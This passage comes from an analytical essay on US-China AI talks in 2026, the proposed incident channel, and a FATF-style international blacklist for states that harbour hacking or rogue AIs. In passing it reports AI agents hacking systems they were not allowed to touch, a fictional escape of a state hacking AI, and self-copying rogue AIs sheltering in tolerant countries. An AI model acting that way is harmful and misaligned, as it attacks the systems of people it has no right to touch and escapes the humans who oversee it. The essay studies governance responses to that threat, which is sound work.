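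There was no signed text, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but mentions neither AI nor cyberattacks. Bessent's protocol would have dealt with only part of the problem. A government can stop gangs from getting a model and still ignore a gang that already has one, and the protocol didn't cover the hackers who work for either state.

When reporters asked Trump whether he had raised cyberattacks with Xi, he said he had, and that Xi had talked about American attacks on China. "What they do, we do too," he added. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* treats the remark as a surprising concession, since American intelligence agencies call China the most active and persistent cyber threat to the United States. Chinese state hackers have broken into American energy, water and communications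 networks, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a future conflict.

The remark was candid, and two governments that admit to hacking each other may find it easier to discuss limits. But it also weakens any American demand that China stop. The administration had already put trade first in December 2025, when it paused plans to sanction China over Salt Typhoon, a huge breach of American phone networks, because officials feared damaging a trade deal. A host state with enough to offer can evidently lower its chance of a penalty.

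### What the leaders agreed in Washington and Shenzhen

China and the US held their first official AI dialogue during trade talks in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026), which quotes China's commerce ministry. American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

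Trump and Xi met on 24 September. The next day the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes China's State Council, which confirmed both points a day later in almost the same words. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls the technology AI.

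Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. Such a channel could carry a warning about a rogue AI within minutes, but the government receiving it would not have to act.

On military crises, China's foreign ministry said the two sides had agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They had not yet signed it. The summit seems to have produced nothing on cyberattacks. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao summarised the American fact sheet item by item, and its summary includes matters as minor as the loan of two pandas to Atlanta's zoo but has no entry on hacking.

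Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent announced the launch of a new AI dialogue in November. This may have been the exchange the two sides had promised in September.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Some coverage, such as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), made the result sound firmer than it was. Bessent later described an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. During the same trip, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

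The Shenzhen agreement is therefore an oral understanding that only one side has described, and reports of a signed pact are wrong. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi publicly called for AI to remain under human control, but that is a much vaguer aim.

The understanding probably would not cover most hacking. It concerns military decisions, and its limit on autonomy applies only to "major military actions", according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. An AI that steals cryptocurrency, or copies a ministry's files as in the GTG-1002 campaign, isn't carrying out a major military action.

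### Common enemies and separate secrets

Both governments have good reasons to fear an AI that nobody controls. Lee argues in *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI* that Beijing cares as much about preserving its political system and social stability as it does about catching up with the United States. If an advanced AI hacked state institutions or spread disinformation that caused disorder, China's leaders would want to control it whatever the Americans did. China has also had a warning at home. According to Trager, Tencent is among the companies whose agents have hacked systems they were not supposed to touch.

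Chinese policy reflects some of this concern. In Washington on 24 September, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", while Trump wanted no new guardrails, according to The Business Times' *‘Thucydides Trap’, Taiwan warning and AI divide*. China has also released an "AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0", which emphasises risk management and safe, controllable AI. Lee takes this as a sign that Beijing treats AI safety as a national risk.

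The two countries already cooperate against some criminals. In August 2026 China arrested 21 of its citizens on suspicion of making drug ingredients and supplying them to illegal producers in North America. It acted on intelligence from American law enforcement, according to Lianhe Zaobao's summary of the fact sheet. Xi said in Shenzhen that joint work against online fraud had also produced results. Victims of a harmful AI would need this kind of action from a host state. But drug suppliers and fraudsters presumably do little for Chinese intelligence, so China gives up less by arresting them than it would by stopping hackers it finds useful.

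Cooperation becomes much harder when the dangerous AI belongs to one of the two governments. In the HACCA report's fictional escape, American analysts could not tell the public that the weapon was their own. A warning through the incident channel would have revealed the weapon to Beijing, and Beijing might not have believed that the escape was an accident. A Chinese agent that escaped into American networks would create the same problem.

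Even warning about someone else's AI can reveal secrets, because the warning may show how a spy agency was watching the server. Trump has little interest in sharing anyway, and said of American AI in September, "I'm not looking to open it up." Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, said in November that America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

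Lee describes the rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would gain by slowing down together, but each fears that the other would race ahead. This describes the dispute over the pace of AI development well, but it fits the problem of states sheltering rogue AIs less well. A government that disconnects a rogue AI doesn't fall behind in the race, and if the AI is doing damage at home, disconnecting it is worthwhile even if the rival does nothing in return. The dilemma returns if the AI is mostly hurting the rival.

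Experts disagree about how much to ask of the talks. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, wants a crisis mechanism with red lines on matters such as AI-enabled hacking, model theft and use by non-state groups. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too much to ask at this stage. Instead, they would have technical experts exchange methods for testing and controlling models. They say a 2024 meeting in Geneva went badly because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. In *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, Singer (2026) also writes that the countries can cooperate without trusting each other.

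A modest exchange is easier to start and could help both countries prevent AIs from escaping. It would do little to help an official who learns that an AI is attacking hospitals from a data centre in the other country. To deal with such an attack, the two sides would at least have to define an incident, decide what a warning should contain and name someone with the power to disconnect machines. They could also let a government report a dangerous AI without explaining where it came from. That would make disclosure easier, although the other side would still have to decide whether to believe the warning.

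### How the money-laundering blacklist works

Trager doubts that the United States and China will soon sign a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. In *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026, he proposed a new international body that would set safety standards for AI and list the countries that fail to meet them. His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards for laws against money laundering and terrorist financing and lists countries that fall short.

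The FATF assesses whether a country's laws and regulators stop financial crime, rather than inspecting individual banks. It puts countries that fall short on a "grey" list or, in the worst cases, a "black" list, and tells its members to examine transactions with blacklisted countries more closely. Most of the damage comes from how private banks respond. A bank that mishandles a risky customer could face fines in the billions and lose the relationships it needs to process dollars, so many banks stop dealing with blacklisted countries. Grey-listed countries face higher costs and lose investment.

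A listing therefore hurts a country even if no other government imposes a new sanction. It also doesn't depend on solving a particular crime. In the tolerance calculation, other states must first establish that an operation ran from the host's territory with its knowledge, which hackers can hide much more easily than a country can hide its failure to supervise its banks.

Trager says the FATF has been very effective. The G7, a group of rich democracies, created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a declaration. Its membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. It adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

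These figures show that governments take the standards seriously, but they don't measure the effect on money laundering. The FATF seems to work best on places that depend on international finance. For example, it put the United Arab Emirates on its grey list in 2022 and took it off two years later, after the country tightened its controls.

The FATF's record is much worse with states that host cybercriminals. It has called for countermeasures against North Korea since 2011, and it blacklisted Myanmar in October 2022. North Korea went on to steal billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, which can be moved without a bank's approval, and Myanmar's scam compounds kept growing. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but did not put it on either list. It decides by consensus, so a few friendly members can block a country's listing.

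### Applying the model to AI

The body Trager proposes would require governments to write its standards into national law. The standards might ban models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and require companies to accept outside monitoring and safety tests. They might also allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision and if people could stop the process.

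Members could refuse to buy AI products from companies whose supply chains run through a listed country. They could also refuse to sell that country advanced chips, cloud computing or the most capable models. The threat is serious because few places make chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands could withhold its lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Germany could withhold the optics. South Korea makes memory, and Japan and Taiwan supply materials.

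Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) had already developed part of this idea. They proposed certifying countries and suggested that a country might have to restrict trade with uncertified ones to get its own certificate. Under such a rule, a country that sold chips to a listed state would risk being listed itself, much as a bank endangers its own business by serving a risky customer.

Companies that rent out computing power would play the part of the banks. They would look for signs of rule-breaking in their data centres and report it, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, which summarised the essay. If every member imposed the same requirement, a company would have less reason to fear losing customers to a laxer rival. Over time the reports could feed a worldwide register of computing power, which would make it easier to find the machines a rogue AI was using.

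A commentary in Fortune (2026) had already argued that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control, because private firms develop AI on commercial infrastructure around the world. But banks obey the FATF's warnings because they need access to dollars, which the United States can cut off. A cloud company would need to fear a comparable loss before it turned away a profitable customer.

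State tolerance also makes it harder to judge who is complying. Trager says it would be easy to check whether a country had adopted the standards, because laws are public. But Russia has laws against hacking, and its police choose when to enforce them. A useful assessment would also have to cover enforcement, for instance by measuring how many foreign complaints the police answered and how quickly they disconnected the servers.

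Trager thinks countries could set up the body within months. That may be true of the organisation, but its sanctions could take much longer. The FATF published its first blacklist in 2000, 11 years after its creation.

### Which hosts a listing would change

In the earlier invented example, a tolerant host gains 50 from tolerating the hackers and expects to lose 30. The table adds invented figures for the expected loss from a listing, to show why a listing would work on some governments and not others.

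| Host state | Chance of a listing | Loss if listed | Total expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small trading country | 30% | 100 | 60 | Stops the hackers |
| Isolated country | 100% | 5 | 35 | Tolerates them |
| Powerful country with a veto | 2% | 200 | 34 | Tolerates them |

North Korea is isolated and would certainly fail the standards, but sanctions already keep most advanced chips out, so blacklisting it would deprive it of little. Russia has been in a similar position since it invaded Ukraine, though it trades more and has more friendly governments that might object. Ransomware gangs also use ordinary servers, so a ban on advanced chips would hardly affect them.

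The ban could still help against a rogue AI. In the earlier example of self-copying AIs, the tolerant country ended the year with 233 copies, but a shortage of chips could have held it to 20. Other countries that keep chips out of a safe haven limit how many large models can hide there, even if they never persuade its government to act. They would also have to block remote access, because an agent on a Russian server can use a model that runs elsewhere.

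China is the main test of whether a listing could influence a state that makes its own chips. Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics* reports that Chinese factories can't make enough advanced chips, and that analysts privately admit the country's AI companies would suffer greatly without American ones. A listing would therefore hurt China now, but less each year as its chip production improves. If China eventually had chips to spare, it could also supply other listed countries, which would make the blacklist much less effective.

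China might never be listed. Trager wants to give the United States and China permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus. He says neither would be exempt from the rules, but consensus would presumably let each block its own listing and those of friendly states. Without permanent seats, neither would be likely to join. The United States might also fall short of the standard, since Congress has not passed a law requiring AI companies to accept outside safety tests.

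The Trump administration seems unlikely to accept the idea soon. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Trager responds that the American and Chinese governments might join once enough trading partners had, because their companies sell abroad and need foreign suppliers. He concedes that the body could not stop secret government programmes without chip tracking and on-site inspections. A state could therefore pass every public test even if it had built a hacking AI and lost control of it.

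### What middle powers can do

Trager believes the body would be worth creating even without the United States and China. Middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea and the members of the European Union could start it. Together they have large markets and control several steps in chip production.

LaForge and Orr want such countries to begin by opening their markets only to AI companies that accept safety tests before release and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They also suggest shared test facilities and a common system for monitoring and reporting incidents. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for closer coordination and an international AI agency. LaForge and Orr hope for a joint plan before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

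Losing market access is a strong threat to a company like OpenAI, which has customers around the world. That threat could have changed how OpenAI tested its agents before they broke into Australian websites. But it wouldn't deter ransomware gangs or rogue AIs, which don't need permission to sell anything. A country that shuts out the best models also deprives its own businesses of them, and the US government might retaliate against rules that hurt American companies.

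Withholding chipmaking equipment would affect hostile states more directly, but the suppliers would have to act together. If the Netherlands refused to sell its machines and every other supplier kept trading, Dutch companies would bear most of the cost.

China and the United States are competing for these countries' support. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in China. In September, G20 ministers, including China's, endorsed policies that favour innovation. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents the endorsement as the start of an American response. A country that depends on either power for chips or loans may hesitate to join a body that could blacklist that power.

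The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* expresses doubt that states will restrain a technology they associate with survival and military advantage. This is a serious objection to a coordinated slowdown, but a weaker one to a promise to disconnect AI that is attacking other countries, because a government can keep that promise without giving up its own models.

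Middle powers can make that promise without waiting for American or Chinese consent. They can require their data centres to know who is renting large numbers of chips, give one official the authority to disconnect them at any hour, and agree to answer each other's warnings within a fixed time. These steps would go further than the voluntary UN norms. In the earlier example of ten host countries, if better preparation raised each country's chance of cooperating from 95 to 99 per cent, the chance that all ten would cooperate would rise from about 60 to about 90 per cent.
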